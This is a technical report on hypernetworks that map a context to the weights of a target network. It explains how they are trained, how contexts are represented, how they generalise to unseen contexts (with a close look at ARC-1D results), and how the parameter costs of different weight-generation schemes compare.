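# Hypernetworks that map context to model parameters, and how they generalise to unseen contexts

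## What a hypernetwork is and what counts as an unseen context

A hypernetwork is a neural network that outputs the weights of another neural network. Weights are the adjustable numbers inside a network. Each layer multiplies its input by weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function to the next layer, so two networks with the same layout but different weights compute different functions. Ordinary training fixes the weights, and the network then uses the same weights for every input. A hypernetwork makes the weights depend on a second input, the context, which describes the situation the model has to work in, such as the friction of the floor under a robot, the length of the robot's legs, or a written description of a task.

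A hypernetwork outputs weights for any context in the right format, including contexts not seen in training, but those weights aren't guaranteed to work well. How likely they are to work well depends heavily on how the new context differs from the training contexts.

### The two networks and their training

The network that processes the actual data is the target network (some authors say main or primary network). Write it as

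y = f(x; θ)

where x is the data, y the output and θ the weights. For a walking robot, x might hold the joint angles and speeds, and y the motor commands. The hypernetwork h supplies θ from the context c:

θ = h(c; φ)

Here φ denotes the hypernetwork's own weights, and the combined model is y = f(x; h(c; φ)). For a fixed context, h has to run only once, and f can process any number of inputs with the resulting θ.

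In this arrangement, as Chauhan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Brief Review of Hypernetworks in Deep Learning*, set it out, training changes only φ. A training step starts with a context, for which h outputs θ. The target network uses θ to turn x into a prediction, and a loss function L measures the error. Backpropagation, the standard method for working out how much each weight contributed to an error, then gives the gradient ∂L/∂θ. In an ordinary network the optimiser would now adjust θ. Here θ is itself an output, so the calculation goes one step further back by the chain rule,

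∂L/∂φ = ∂L/∂θ · ∂θ/∂φ

and the optimiser adjusts φ instead. Nobody has to know the right weights for any context beforehand, because the error on the task is enough. *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026) gives the objective in one line: choose φ to minimise the average of L(f(x; h(c; φ)), y) over contexts and data.

Since all contexts share one φ, a training step that improves the weights for one context also changes the weights for the others. Chauhan and colleagues call this soft weight sharing, in contrast to hard weight sharing, where several tasks use the same layers. Soft sharing lets the training contexts influence the weights generated for a new context, and it can transfer mistakes as easily as useful knowledge.

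The hypernetwork need not generate all of θ. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so h would need a million outputs for that layer alone. Many designs generate only a small part of the target network and share the rest across all contexts. For example, *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) generates only the weights of an adapter, a small module added to each of the networks that make up a controller for simulated machines.

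### Fast weights, layer embeddings and outside contexts

The idea behind hypernetworks predates the term. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, trace it to complaints in the early 1980s that the weights of artificial networks stay fixed while a network is in use. Some researchers responded by combining slow-changing and fast-changing weights in one network, but none of these early proposals included a way to learn how the fast weights should change.

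*Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes a slow network S that outputs changes to the weights of a fast network F. Gradients that pass through F train S. In one experiment, the system received a stream of events A, B and C, and F had to switch on its output at the first B after the latest A, however long the gap. F had no internal loops to hold a memory, so it had to store the occurrence of A in its weights. With one output of S for each weight of F, the system learned the task within 300 time steps. Schmidhuber pointed out that this design needs more outputs as F gains weights. He also tried a design with fewer outputs, one for each unit at either end of F's connections, in which each weight change was the product of two outputs. That version took up to 800 steps. Later papers usually cite the journal article *Learning to Control Fast-Weight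 Memories* (Schmidhuber, 1992).

The word "hypernetwork" comes from *HyperNetworks* (Ha, Dai and Le, 2016), which credits Schmidhuber's fast weights. Irie and Gershman call the term a rebranding, which is fair to the core idea. However, Schmidhuber's 1991 networks had only a handful of units, while Ha and colleagues generated weights for deep image classifiers and large recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence step by step and keep a memory of earlier steps).

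The first of these hypernetworks, which Ha and colleagues built for image classification, took learned embeddings as input rather than a context in the sense used here. Each layer of the target network had one or more embeddings, which are vectors of 64 numbers learned along with the other parameters. One small hypernetwork turned these embeddings into the filters of 36 layers, to reduce the number of learnable parameters. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, that number fell from 2.236 million to 0.148 million, about a fifteenth as many, while the error rose from 5.66% to 7.23%. The layers had to resemble one another more than they would have if trained freely, which reduced accuracy somewhat.

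Once such a network has been trained, its embeddings are fixed, so h generates the same weights every time. The network has only 36 layers, so h never has to generalise to a new one. An outside context, however, can take a value after training that h has never received. The equations are the same in both cases, but generating weights for an outside context is a much harder task because φ has to work for inputs that were not used to choose it.

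The recurrent version in the same paper is an intermediate case. A second recurrent network computes new embeddings at every time step from the current input and the target network's memory, so a new text produces new weights. To save memory, these embeddings only rescale the rows of a fixed weight matrix. The context is the recent history of the sequence, much as it was in Schmidhuber's experiments. When the model generated Wikipedia-like text one character at a time, the largest weight changes tended to fall between words.

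Chauhan and colleagues sort hypernetworks into three groups by their input, which can be a task, data, or random noise. Random noise is used to generate many slightly different networks, and the variation in their predictions indicates how uncertain a prediction is. The first two groups are the relevant ones for unseen contexts, since a noise vector does not describe any situation.

### The alternatives

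Using a hypernetwork means building and training an extra network, and Chauhan and colleagues advise against it wherever an ordinary network works. There are three simpler alternatives.

The most direct approach is to train a separate model for each context. This prevents interference between contexts, but it also means that no model benefits from another context's data, and storage grows with each context added. In *Modular Deep Learning*, Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023) count it as an advantage of small add-on modules that each new task needs only a module instead of another copy of a large network. Training separate models provides no model for an unseen context, so somebody must either collect data and train again or use the model of a context that looks similar.

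At the other extreme, domain randomisation trains one network y = f(x; θ) on many contexts without giving it c as an input, in the hope that what works across all of them will also work in a new one. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it the easiest way to bring training conditions closer to test conditions. It is sometimes sufficient. Benad and colleagues found that it did well on a simulated two-legged walker with varying gravity and motor strength, and took this as a sign that context information can even be a hindrance. It fails when the same x needs different outputs in different contexts, because a function of x alone can give only one. A network with memory is an exception because it may be able to infer the context from what has happened so far.

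The main alternative to a hypernetwork is concatenation, which joins the context to the data as extra input features and trains one fixed network, y = f(x, c; θ). Pfeiffer and colleagues classify this as "input composition". A concatenation network can respond differently to the same x in different contexts without a second network. A hypernetwork's generated weights multiply x by numbers that depend on c, whereas a concatenated context first enters as an added term. Any case for hypernetworks has to show that they outperform this baseline. Domain randomisation is also worth running as a baseline, since access to c may not help. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites earlier experiments in which direct access to the context was not always beneficial, and describes how best to use it as an open question.

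### Kinds of unseen context

The most careful vocabulary for new contexts comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use an example with two factors, friction and gravity. In each training context, one factor is fixed at 1 and the other lies between 0.5 and 1. On a chart of friction against gravity, these contexts form two lines that meet at a corner.

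A test context on one of those lines, at a value not used in training, requires interpolation. Friction of 0.2 or gravity of 1.5 is outside the training range and requires extrapolation. With several factors, a test can require both, for instance extrapolation in friction and interpolation in gravity.

Friction of 0.5 with gravity of 0.5 is an example of a third case, recombination. Each value occurred in training, but never both at once, so the agent has had no chance to learn what low friction does under low gravity. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation and define it by the convex hull of the training contexts, the region a rubber band would enclose if stretched around them. But their own examples (0.5 with 0.5, and 0.5 with 0.9) fall outside the hull of the two lines, which is a triangle where friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5. The examples do fit the plainer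 description that their survey also gives, known values in an unseen combination, and this report uses "recombination" in that sense from here on.

Recombination also matters outside physics. Pfeiffer and colleagues give the example of Guaraní, a South American language that has no annotated data for dependency parsing, which means marking how the words in a sentence depend on one another. A system can still learn about Guaraní from plain text and about parsing from other languages, then combine the two.

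Guaraní would pose a different kind of problem if it were entirely absent from training. Friction values lie on a scale, so a new value is closer to some training values than to others. Languages, types of motor fault and robot designs are categories, and a bare label for a new category doesn't show which known ones it resembles. Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation along a scale to be easiest, followed by new combinations that involve known categories, then extrapolation along a scale, and finally a category absent from training. Generalising to a factor that never varied in training is at least as hard. If every training run took place in still air, the context vector may have no entry for wind, and even if it has one, the hypernetwork has no examples from which to learn how wind should change the weights.

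### Test contexts and test inputs

To measure generalisation to unseen contexts, researchers have to keep some contexts out of training. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) states the usual rule that the training and test contexts must not overlap and that the test must be zero-shot, with no fine-tuning or adaptation period. Its definition draws both sets from the same distribution, so it covers interpolation but not extrapolation. Benad and colleagues use three non-overlapping sets of 20 contexts, one for training, one for testing interpolation and one for testing extrapolation. They run the trained agent ten times in each context and repeat the training from ten random starting points.

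Training and held-out contexts can be disjoint sets and still have a lot in common. In one simulated system, the context consists of a mass and a sign, +1 or −1, which determines whether the motor commands act in reverse. Because there are only two signs, a held-out context is new because of its mass. Good results on this system are therefore evidence about generalisation to new masses, but little evidence about generalisation to a third kind of motor behaviour.

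Some benchmarks cannot separate the cases. Procgen, a suite of video games from OpenAI, generates each level from a random seed, and the standard test is to train an agent on 200 levels and evaluate it on the full range. The seed is the context, but seed 57 does not lie between 56 and 58 in any useful sense. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend environments in which the experimenter can set at least some of the factors directly. They also warn against judging agents only by the generalisation gap, the difference between performance in training and test contexts, because an agent that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero.

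A more common mistake is to hold out data but not contexts. In medicine, each patient can count as a context, because patients react differently to the same treatment. If a team splits its records at random, most patients will have some visits in the training set and others in the test set, so the test measures how well the model handles new visits by familiar patients. A look-up table with one set of weights per patient could pass this test, but it would have no weights for a new patient. To test generalisation to unseen contexts, the test set must contain only patients who are absent from training. The number of contexts also matters separately from the amount of data, because a thousand more visits by the same ten patients still give the hypernetwork only ten examples of how the weights should depend on the patient.

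### A one-weight example

The distinctions are easiest to see in a target network with a single weight:

y = w(c) · x

Both x and c are ordinary numbers. In context c the correct output is c² times x, so the ideal weight is c². Training covers five contexts, c = 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, for which the ideal weights are 0, 0.25, 1, 2.25 and 4. The hypernetwork takes c and outputs w. It is trained on pairs of x and y from each context, not on the ideal weights.

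The model has to interpolate at c = 0.75, where the correct weight is 0.5625, and extrapolate at c = 3, where it is 9. Testing recombination would require a second factor. A new value of x at c = 1 tests neither interpolation nor extrapolation, since any model with w(1) = 1 gets it right regardless of its weights at other values of c. The training set determines the curve w(c) at only five points, no matter how many values of x it contains, and infinitely many curves pass through those points.

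## How the context is represented and inferred

In the one-weight example, the context c was a number, so a new context of 0.75 lay between 0.5 and 1 before any training. A film, a phone user or a writing task has no such predefined position, so someone has to decide how to turn it into the context embedding z, the vector from which the hypernetwork computes weights. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) calls this a central design choice because the embedding determines how specific and adaptable the generated weights are.

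The choice of embedding matters most for unseen contexts, because a neural network's output can change only by a limited amount for a given change in its input. *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* points out that a hypernetwork therefore cannot generate very different networks for contexts with nearly identical embeddings, even if those contexts need them. A good embedding puts contexts close together when they need similar weights. An unseen context then receives weights like those of its neighbours, and those weights have a fair chance of working.

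### Numbers, sets and identifiers

A measured number, such as a mass or a coefficient of friction, can be used directly as the embedding, because a new value lies on the same scale as the known ones.

In *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection*, the context is the set of measurements available for a case, such as which tests a patient has had. The paper learns vectors for each measurement and combines them into an embedding with a small attention network. A simpler encoding is a mask, with a 1 for each available measurement and a 0 for each missing one, but it doesn't capture how similar the measurements are. Replacing a blood test with a near-duplicate changes the mask as much as replacing it with an unrelated questionnaire. On four datasets, the distance between two learned embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.92 to 0.997 with how differently the two generated classifiers behaved,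 compared with 0.54 to 0.65 for the distance between masks. The correlations for learned embeddings are high partly because the classifiers are generated from those embeddings. The gain in performance was small, with an average F1 score (a measure of classification quality, out of 100) over nine tabular datasets of 71.56, compared with 71.04 for masks.

An identifier only names the context. It is usually a one-hot vector, which has one entry per training context, with a 1 for the current context and 0 everywhere else. All one-hot vectors are equally far apart, so a new one is no closer to one known context than to another. The hypernetwork's first layer multiplies the vector by a matrix, which amounts to selecting one column. Even if the designer reserves a spare column for a future context, the corresponding entry in the vector is 0 throughout training, so the column never receives a gradient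 and its values contain no information about that context.

One way to handle an unseen context is to fit a new embedding to data from it, as CoDA, a method for modelling physical systems, does with a short code for each system. This fitting means the method isn't zero-shot. Another way is to train an identifier that stands for "unknown". Volk, Ben-David and colleagues did this for text classifiers in *Example-based Hypernetworks for Multi-source Adaptation to Unseen Domains* (2022). In their simplest model, the hypernetwork receives the name of the domain a text comes from, such as German book reviews, and generates the weights of the final classifier. They replaced the name with an "unknown" token in a proportion of the training examples, and used the same token for every text from an unseen domain.

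They tested this on judging whether product reviews were positive, using combinations of language and product type where neither appeared in training. Average accuracy was 83.7%, against 75.0% for the same language model with an ordinary classifier and 81.8% for the best baseline, which combined a separate expert for each training domain. But the token is always the same, so every unseen domain received the same classifier weights, and the improvement cannot have come from fitting them to the new domain. More likely, training with the token produced a good general-purpose classifier, and training with the names improved the language model that all domains share.

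Volk and colleagues also tried to describe the unseen domain. A second language model read each test example and wrote a short "signature" of words associated with the training domains, so an unseen domain was described as a mixture of known ones. For a sentence pair about rural mail delivery, from an unseen domain of government documents, the signature was "travel: city, area, town, reports, modern". Giving the hypernetwork signatures instead of the token raised accuracy on the reviews by just 0.2 points and lowered the score on a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, by 0.1. Also adding the signature to the text that the language model read helped more, raising the two scores by a further 0.6 and 3.1 points.

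### Text, examples and recent history

A text encoder can map any context that someone can describe in words to a vector. In *Parametric Skills* (2026), a frozen encoder g turns the description s of a skill into a vector z = g(s), and the hypernetwork maps z to the weights of a LoRA, an adapter that adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix of a large network. The encoder has usually learned from far more text than the hypernetwork's training tasks contain, so it places a new description near others with a similar meaning. However, descriptions with similar meanings can require different weights. For example, "Sort the list in ascending order" and "sort the list in descending order" share their topic and nearly all their words but require opposite outputs. Other designs start from whole documents, code repositories or video frames, according to the survey of earlier work in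 *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026).

A hypernetwork can infer a context from example data, even if nobody has described that context. *Contextual HyperNetworks for Novel Feature Adaptation* (Lamb, Li and colleagues, 2021) does this for films newly added to a recommendation system. Its hypernetwork takes 0 to 32 existing ratings of a new film, along with the film's genres and its release year (scaled to lie between 0 and 1), and generates the weights that predict how each user would rate it. A small network processes each rating together with the base model's internal representation of the user who gave it. The results are added up, so the order of the ratings has no effect and their number can vary. If the same users like the new film and an older one, the two films get similar sums. When there are no ratings, the hypernetwork uses only the genres and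 year.

With fewer than eight ratings, this method was competitive with MAML and predicted better than every other baseline. MAML learns a good starting point and then fine-tunes it on the ratings. Lamb and colleagues varied the number of ratings during training so that one hypernetwork could handle either few or many.

In *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) generated a LoRA for each phone user from examples of that user's past writing, and tested the method on users absent from training. They expect it to work when a new user resembles the training users or falls between them. It would work poorly for a user with very unusual habits, and they think only fine-tuning would help much there.

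Recent history is a set of examples that arrives over time. An agent that has just started to move has little evidence about its context, so the first embeddings are guesses, and the weights improve only as evidence accumulates. DMA\*-SH, the controller with shared adapters by Benad and colleagues, infers context this way. Long histories also need compression. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs*, which works from a stream of conversations with a language model, criticises methods that generate one adapter per chunk of input and merge them, because the merged adapter's signal weakens roughly as 1/√N for N chunks.

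### Identifiers and examples compared on ARC-1D

*On-the-fly Weight Generation* (Fehr and Torr, 2026) compared a hypernetwork that receives only examples with one that also receives an identifier. Both were tested on ARC-1D, a collection of puzzles in which a hidden rule transforms one row of coloured cells into another. The rule might move a block by two cells, mirror it, fill it in or remove stray cells. Each puzzle, or episode, contains three input-output pairs that follow the rule and a fourth input whose output must be predicted.

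They kept 14 of the 18 transformations, mainly those that a model can carry out without looking at the three pairs again. The benchmark has 50 episodes per transformation, which they split into 40 for training, 5 for validation and 5 for testing. Recolouring and shifting the rows expanded the training set to 561,000 episodes.

The hypernetwork has about 10,000 parameters. A small transformer (a network that uses attention to relate the parts of a sequence) reads the three pairs and condenses them into one vector. A decoder turns this vector into the weights of a second transformer with about 1,400 parameters. The decoder generates all of them except the table that converts colours into vectors, which the two networks share. The generated model then transforms new rows on its own. The version with an identifier adds a fixed random vector, one for each transformation, to the condensed vector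 before decoding.

Fehr and Torr tested generalisation in two ways. First, they trained the hypernetwork on all 14 transformations and tested it on ten compositions, such as mirroring a row and then filling it. Second, they left out each transformation in turn, trained on the other 13 and tested on the missing one. Exact match means every cell in the output row is correct, and cell accuracy is the share of correct cells.

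| Test | Measure | With identifier | Examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 known transformations | Exact match | 93.0% | 57.4% |
| Ten unseen compositions | Exact match | 0.05% | 1.00% |
| Ten unseen compositions | Cell accuracy | 67.7% | 75.5% |
| 13 known transformations | Exact match | 97.0% | 64.7% |
| Left-out transformation | Exact match | 0.29% | 9.14% |
| Left-out transformation | Cell accuracy | 68.5% | 81.9% |

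Removing the identifier made the model much worse on known transformations and better on unseen ones. The 97.0% result shows that the generated network is large enough to represent these rules, so the loss on known transformations comes from errors in inferring the transformation from the examples. When a label identifies the transformation, training does little to make the encoder learn to infer it from the pairs, and the label does not help with a new transformation at test time.

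However, the comparison also depends on what the model with identifiers received when it had no valid label. For a left-out transformation, Fehr and Torr set the identifier vector to zero, and for a composition they added the vectors of its two parts. The decoder had received neither kind of input in training. It may therefore have failed because it had not learned to handle a missing label, rather than because labels prevent generalisation. Hiding the identifier in some training episodes, as Volk and colleagues did with their "unknown" token, would distinguish between these explanations. Learning the identifier vectors instead of fixing them, or adding them before the encoder, still left exact match on left-out transformations between 0% and 1.1%.

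Most of the 9.14% average also comes from one transformation, Pattern Copy, which scored 96%. Three others scored 20%, 8% and 4%, and the remaining ten scored zero. Without Pattern Copy, the average would be about 2.5%. Pattern Copy may have scored well because a multicoloured version of it remained in the training set, but in the reverse test, the multicoloured version was left out and scored zero. On the compositions, the examples-only model solved 20 of 2,000 instances and the model with identifiers solved one. Sixteen of those 20 came from a single composition, removing stray multicoloured cells and then mirroring.

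Cell accuracy looks much better than this, but it is weak evidence that a model has found the rule. Fehr and Torr do not report how a model that copies its input would score. Moving a solid block by one cell in a row of 30 changes only two cells, so copying the row unchanged scores 93%. If the rule is to move a block of at least three cells by three cells, copying scores 80%. Moving that block by two cells instead, which is a rule from the training set, scores 93%. The examples-only model had a cell accuracy of 91% to 92% on the left-out moves of one, two and three cells, with no exact matches. Copying the input or applying a neighbouring rule could produce such figures.

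These results suggest that a hypernetwork can sometimes infer an unseen transformation from examples well enough to generate a working model, mostly when the training set included a similar one. They are far from showing that it can generate working weights for any new rule.

### How a hypernetwork comes to ignore its context

A hypernetwork can receive a perfectly informative context and still generate the same weights every time. It then amounts to domain randomisation with extra parts. Cheng (2026), in *Context Channel Capacity*, examined how this happens in continual learning, where a model learns several tasks one after another and should not forget the early ones. The paper defines the capacity of the context channel as

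C = max I(c; θ(c))

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that the generated weights θ(c) reveal about the context c, and the maximum is over all possible distributions of contexts. To generate different weights for each of K equally likely tasks, the channel has to carry log₂ K bits, or about 2.3 bits for five tasks.

Cheng also claims to prove that a model with zero capacity must forget as much as possible. The paper's results contradict this, since the models with zero measured capacity forgot from 6% to 97%. Such a model can forget little because one fixed network can sometimes handle all the tasks. Capacity also measures how well a model tells known tasks apart, so a high value doesn't guarantee good weights for a new task. The experiments are more useful than the theorem because they show several separate ways a model can end up not using the context.

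Cheng's hypernetwork computes θ = θ_base + V·h(c), where θ_base is a set of base weights shared across contexts, h is a small network, and V is a matrix that turns h's output into weight changes. If θ_base alone does well on the training contexts, little error remains for h to reduce, and h can end up producing the same output for every context. Cheng countered this by setting θ_base to zero at random during training and by adding a loss term that pushes the embeddings of different tasks apart.

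A network can also ignore a small context when its other input is much larger. Another of Cheng's models, CFlow, gradually transforms a starting set of weights into weights for a task. At each step its network received 4,842 current weights and 32 context numbers. Its accuracy was 92.4% whether the context was right or wrong. When Cheng replaced the learned starting weights with random ones, accuracy fell by 40 points, so the starting weights held the useful information.

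The third cause was a fault in the training code. One encoder summarised the data with running averages that the software left out of its gradient calculation, so no error signal could reach the encoder through them, and its output became almost constant. After Cheng switched to averages of the current batch, which do pass gradients, giving the model the wrong context lowered accuracy by 92.2 points instead of zero.

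The context signal may barely differ between contexts. Cheng divided MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of object images, into five tasks each, with two classes per task. The averages and variances of the pixels in a batch were enough to distinguish the MNIST tasks. On CIFAR-10, these statistics had a cosine similarity above 0.995 across tasks, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 54.4%, compared with 77.7% with the true task identifier.

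Cheng then used gradients as the context, reasoning that different tasks pull the weights in different directions. With the correct labels, gradients from different tasks had a cosine similarity of about −0.19, and accuracy rose to 77.0%. With pseudo-labels (the model's own predictions), the similarity was about 0.95, so the gradients were nearly identical across tasks and useless as a context. The method therefore needs labelled examples. Each CIFAR-10 task contains only two of the ten classes, so a gradient computed from correct labels probably also reveals which two answers are possible.

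### Checking whether the context matters

The most direct check of whether a trained model uses its context is to give it the wrong context and see whether performance drops. The accuracy of Cheng's hypernetwork with digit-task identifiers fell from 98.8% to 1.2% when it received another task's identifier, well below the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. Weights for the task "2 or 3" nearly always produce the answer 2 or 3, which is never right for an image of a 0 or a 1. The context clearly affected the weights, but part of the information it supplied was which digits were possible answers.

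Augenstein and colleagues also swapped context examples to check that their hypernetwork was using them. The single adapter they trained on all users together is a useful baseline for this test. If a hypernetwork beats the shared adapter with a user's own examples but does worse than it with another person's, it is using details of the individual user. Shuffling all contexts at random among the test cases works the same way, but if many contexts are alike, the shuffle changes little and the check can miss a real dependence on context.

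Random or all-zero contexts are easier to produce than swapped ones, but the results are harder to interpret. They may lie far from anything in training, so performance could drop because the input is unusual. Swapped contexts are at least valid inputs. To test generalisation, the swap should be between unseen contexts, because a model can respond correctly to the contexts it was trained on and still treat all new ones alike.

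Researchers can also measure how much the generated weights change between examples. Volk and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of each generated weight across the examples of a test domain and averaged the results. Domains with more variation tended to gain more from the hypernetwork, but the relationship was loose, with a rank correlation of 0.475 over 12 combinations of language and product type and 0.175 in a second set of 12 experiments that changed only the product type.

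Raw similarity between generated weights is an unreliable measure of how much a hypernetwork uses its context. *Latent Merger* (2026) found that adapters generated for different documents share a strong common direction, whereas adapters fine-tuned separately on different documents are almost at right angles. High similarity therefore doesn't prove that a hypernetwork ignores its context, since the differences that matter may be small compared with what the adapters share. Subtracting the average adapter first makes these differences easier to see. Weights can also change a lot with little effect on the output, so comparing behaviour is safer. *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* does this by feeding the same inputs to the networks generated for two contexts and measuring how far their predictions differ.

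### Missing information and misread contexts

Even a hypernetwork that makes full use of its context is limited by what the context contains. Two situations with the same description produce the same z and therefore the same weights. For example, *HyperCT* (2026), a system for analysing chest scans, uses a hypernetwork to generate LoRAs for many layers of an image model. Different layers need different changes, but the hypernetwork would generate the same LoRA for every layer if it received only the embedding of the medical task. *HyperCT* therefore adds a second input that indicates the layer.

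In that case the missing variable was known and easy to supply. Often it isn't. Suppose the context of a walking robot includes the friction of the floor but not the load on its back. In the one-weight model y = w(c)·x, let the correct weight be 1 for an unloaded robot and 3 for a loaded one, at the same friction and with both cases equally common. The average squared error is then

½[(w − 1)² + (w − 3)²] · E[x²]

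where E[x²] is the average of x². The error is smallest at w = 2, which is wrong for both robots, and its value there is E[x²]. In general, the best single weight is the average of the correct weights among situations with the same description, and the remaining error is their variance times E[x²]. More training data or a larger hypernetwork cannot reduce it. Only a better description can.

The average also depends on how often each case occurred in training. If nine in ten training robots carried no load, the best weight would be 1.2. This weight would fail badly in a new warehouse where every robot carries a load. The test would look like interpolation because the recorded friction values are all familiar, but the proportion of robots carrying a load, which was not recorded, would have changed.

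Examples and recent history can reveal unrecorded variables, such as a robot's load, which changes how the robot moves. They help only if the data differ when the variable does. While the robot stands still, its history may look the same with and without the load. Similarly, a set of ARC-1D examples cannot distinguish mirroring a block in place from leaving it alone if every block is symmetrical.

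An encoder can also infer the wrong context even when the data identify the right one. If the context is a number, a small error usually does limited damage. In the earlier example with w(c) = c², inferring c = 1.1 instead of 1 gives a weight of 1.21 instead of 1. When contexts are categories, an error can select the weights for a different context, as in Cheng's test with swapped digit tasks. When Cheng's hypernetwork inferred the task from the images, accuracy was 98.9% with the right context, 53.1% with an all-zero context and 3.7% with the wrong one. If the evidence about a new context is weak, general-purpose weights can be much safer than a confident guess, provided that they were learned by including an "unknown" context in training.

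## How weights are generated, and how this differs from adding context as an input

The context embedding z is usually a short list of numbers, while the target network may need thousands or millions of weights. In simple designs, the part of the hypernetwork that maps z to these weights accounts for most of the hypernetwork's size. It also limits which weights the hypernetwork can produce. Concatenation has no such part because it appends the context to the network's inputs instead of generating weights from it.

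### One forward pass

A recent robot controller has all the usual steps. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *HyperVLA*, built a hypernetwork whose context is a written instruction together with the first camera image of the scene. Two pretrained networks, which stay frozen, turn the instruction and the image into vectors. A context encoder, here a transformer with six layers, combines these vectors into an embedding of 128 numbers. Linear output heads then compute each generated weight as a weighted sum of the embedding's entries,

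θᵢ = Σⱼ zⱼ φᵢⱼ + bᵢ

where φᵢⱼ and bᵢ are learned numbers that stay the same in every context.

The heads produce a list of numbers, which the software cuts into pieces in a fixed order and reshapes into the matrices of the target network. For example, a small target network might have 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units each, and 2 outputs. Its first layer has a 64 × 10 matrix and 64 biases (a bias is a constant added to a unit's sum), so the first 640 numbers fill the matrix row by row and the next 64 become the biases. The second layer takes 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,160 numbers and the output layer takes 2 × 64 + 2 = 130, which brings the total for the network to 4,994.

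Once its weights are generated, the target network runs like any other. In HyperVLA, the generated part is a small transformer with about 0.1 million weights. At every time step, it receives features of the current camera image and outputs the arm's next four movements. It never receives the instruction, which affects the movements only through the weights. The image features come from a network with 86 million parameters that all tasks share. The hypernetwork has 216 million parameters, most of them in the two frozen networks, but it runs only at the start of each attempt at a task.

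HyperVLA took 4 milliseconds per time step, compared with 482 for OpenVLA, a conventional model with 7.6 billion parameters. HyperVLA's speed comes only partly from generating a small network. Octo, another conventional model, needs about as much arithmetic per pass but took 96 milliseconds because it refines each movement over several passes.

### What to generate

A linear output head applied to an embedding of k numbers needs k weights and a bias for each weight it generates, so it has k + 1 times as many parameters as it generates. HyperVLA's embedding has 128 numbers, so its output head needs 128 weights for each generated weight. To generate all 4,994 weights of the small network from a 16-number embedding, the head needs 79,904 weights and 4,994 biases, or 84,898 parameters.

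Chauhan and colleagues list several ways to shrink this layer. One is to give each part of the target network its own output head, which they say divides the number of weights in the last layer by the number of heads. This is true only if the last hidden layer is split among the heads. If all three heads receive the full 16 numbers, they need 16 × 704 + 16 × 4,160 + 16 × 130 = 79,904 weights, the same number as a single head.

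A more reliable way is to generate only one layer and share the others across contexts, as Volk and colleagues did with the final layer of their text classifiers. In the small network, the output layer has 130 weights and biases, and the head that generates them needs 2,210 parameters. But with this approach, the context cannot change how the earlier layers process the data.

Chunking keeps all the weights context-dependent by running one small hypernetwork several times. If each run generates 500 weights, ten runs cover the 4,994 weights, with six outputs unused. *Continual learning with hypernetworks* (2019) makes the chunks differ by giving the hypernetwork a second input, a learned chunk embedding that identifies which part of the target network to fill. If this embedding has 8 numbers and the context embedding has 16, the hypernetwork takes 24 inputs. These must pass through a hidden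 layer, because in a purely linear hypernetwork the chunk embedding would only add an offset that doesn't depend on the context, and a change of context would change all ten chunks in the same way. With 32 hidden units, the hypernetwork has 17,380 parameters, including the chunk embeddings.

Chunking saves more parameters as the target network grows. A network with a million weights needs 2,000 chunks of this size, but each extra chunk adds only the 8 numbers of its embedding, so the hypernetwork has 33,300 parameters, about a thirtieth as many as the network it generates. *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning* (2025) generates deep image classifiers in 200 chunks because a single output layer would have been too large. Each task embedding and each chunk embedding has 32 numbers.

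Papers disagree about the drawbacks of chunking. According to *HyperDeepONet* (2023), it preserves the hypernetwork's expressive power because the chunk embeddings learn what is particular to each group of weights. *Continual Learning with Dependency Preserving Hypernetworks* (2022) argues that chunking treats the chunks as independent when they usually are not, and uses a recurrent hypernetwork instead. The example above supports the second view at least partly. All ten chunks are combinations of the same 32 patterns of 500 numbers plus a constant, so the hypernetwork can produce far fewer networks than its 4,994 outputs suggest.

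Generating weights layer by layer is chunking with one chunk per layer. It keeps each layer's weights together but wastes outputs, since every run has to produce enough numbers for the largest layer. For the small network, three runs produce 12,480 numbers, of which the target network uses 4,994.

The hypernetwork can also generate a change to weights that all contexts share. For the 64 × 64 matrix in the middle of the network, a low-rank change is

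W(z) = W₀ + B(z)A(z)

where W₀ is a shared matrix, B(z) has 64 rows and 4 columns, and A(z) has 4 rows and 64 columns. The product is a full 64 × 64 matrix, but its rank is at most 4, which means that all its rows are combinations of the four rows of A. This is a generated LoRA. It takes 512 outputs instead of 4,096. In return, the context can change the layer's response to only four directions of its 64-dimensional input, and an input at right angles to all four gets the same response as from W₀ alone.

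*Hypernetwork-Based Augmentation* (2020) restricts the generator rather than the change it makes to the weights. For a 64 × 64 matrix and a context of 16 numbers, an unrestricted linear generator needs 65,536 weights in addition to the 4,096 shared ones. The restricted generator needs only 5,120 additional weights, because it gives each row of the matrix one fixed pattern and uses the context only to determine how much of that pattern to add. The resulting change to the matrix can have full rank, but each row can vary only along a straight line.

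The table compares the main options for the small network, without the context encoder.

| What the hypernetwork generates | Outputs per run | Hypernetwork parameters | Shared target weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights at once | 4,994 | 84,898 | 0 |
| All weights, in ten chunks | 500 | 17,380 | 0 |
| The middle matrix | 4,096 | 69,632 | 898 |
| A rank-4 change to the middle matrix | 512 | 8,704 | 4,994 |
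| The output layer | 130 | 2,210 | 4,864 |

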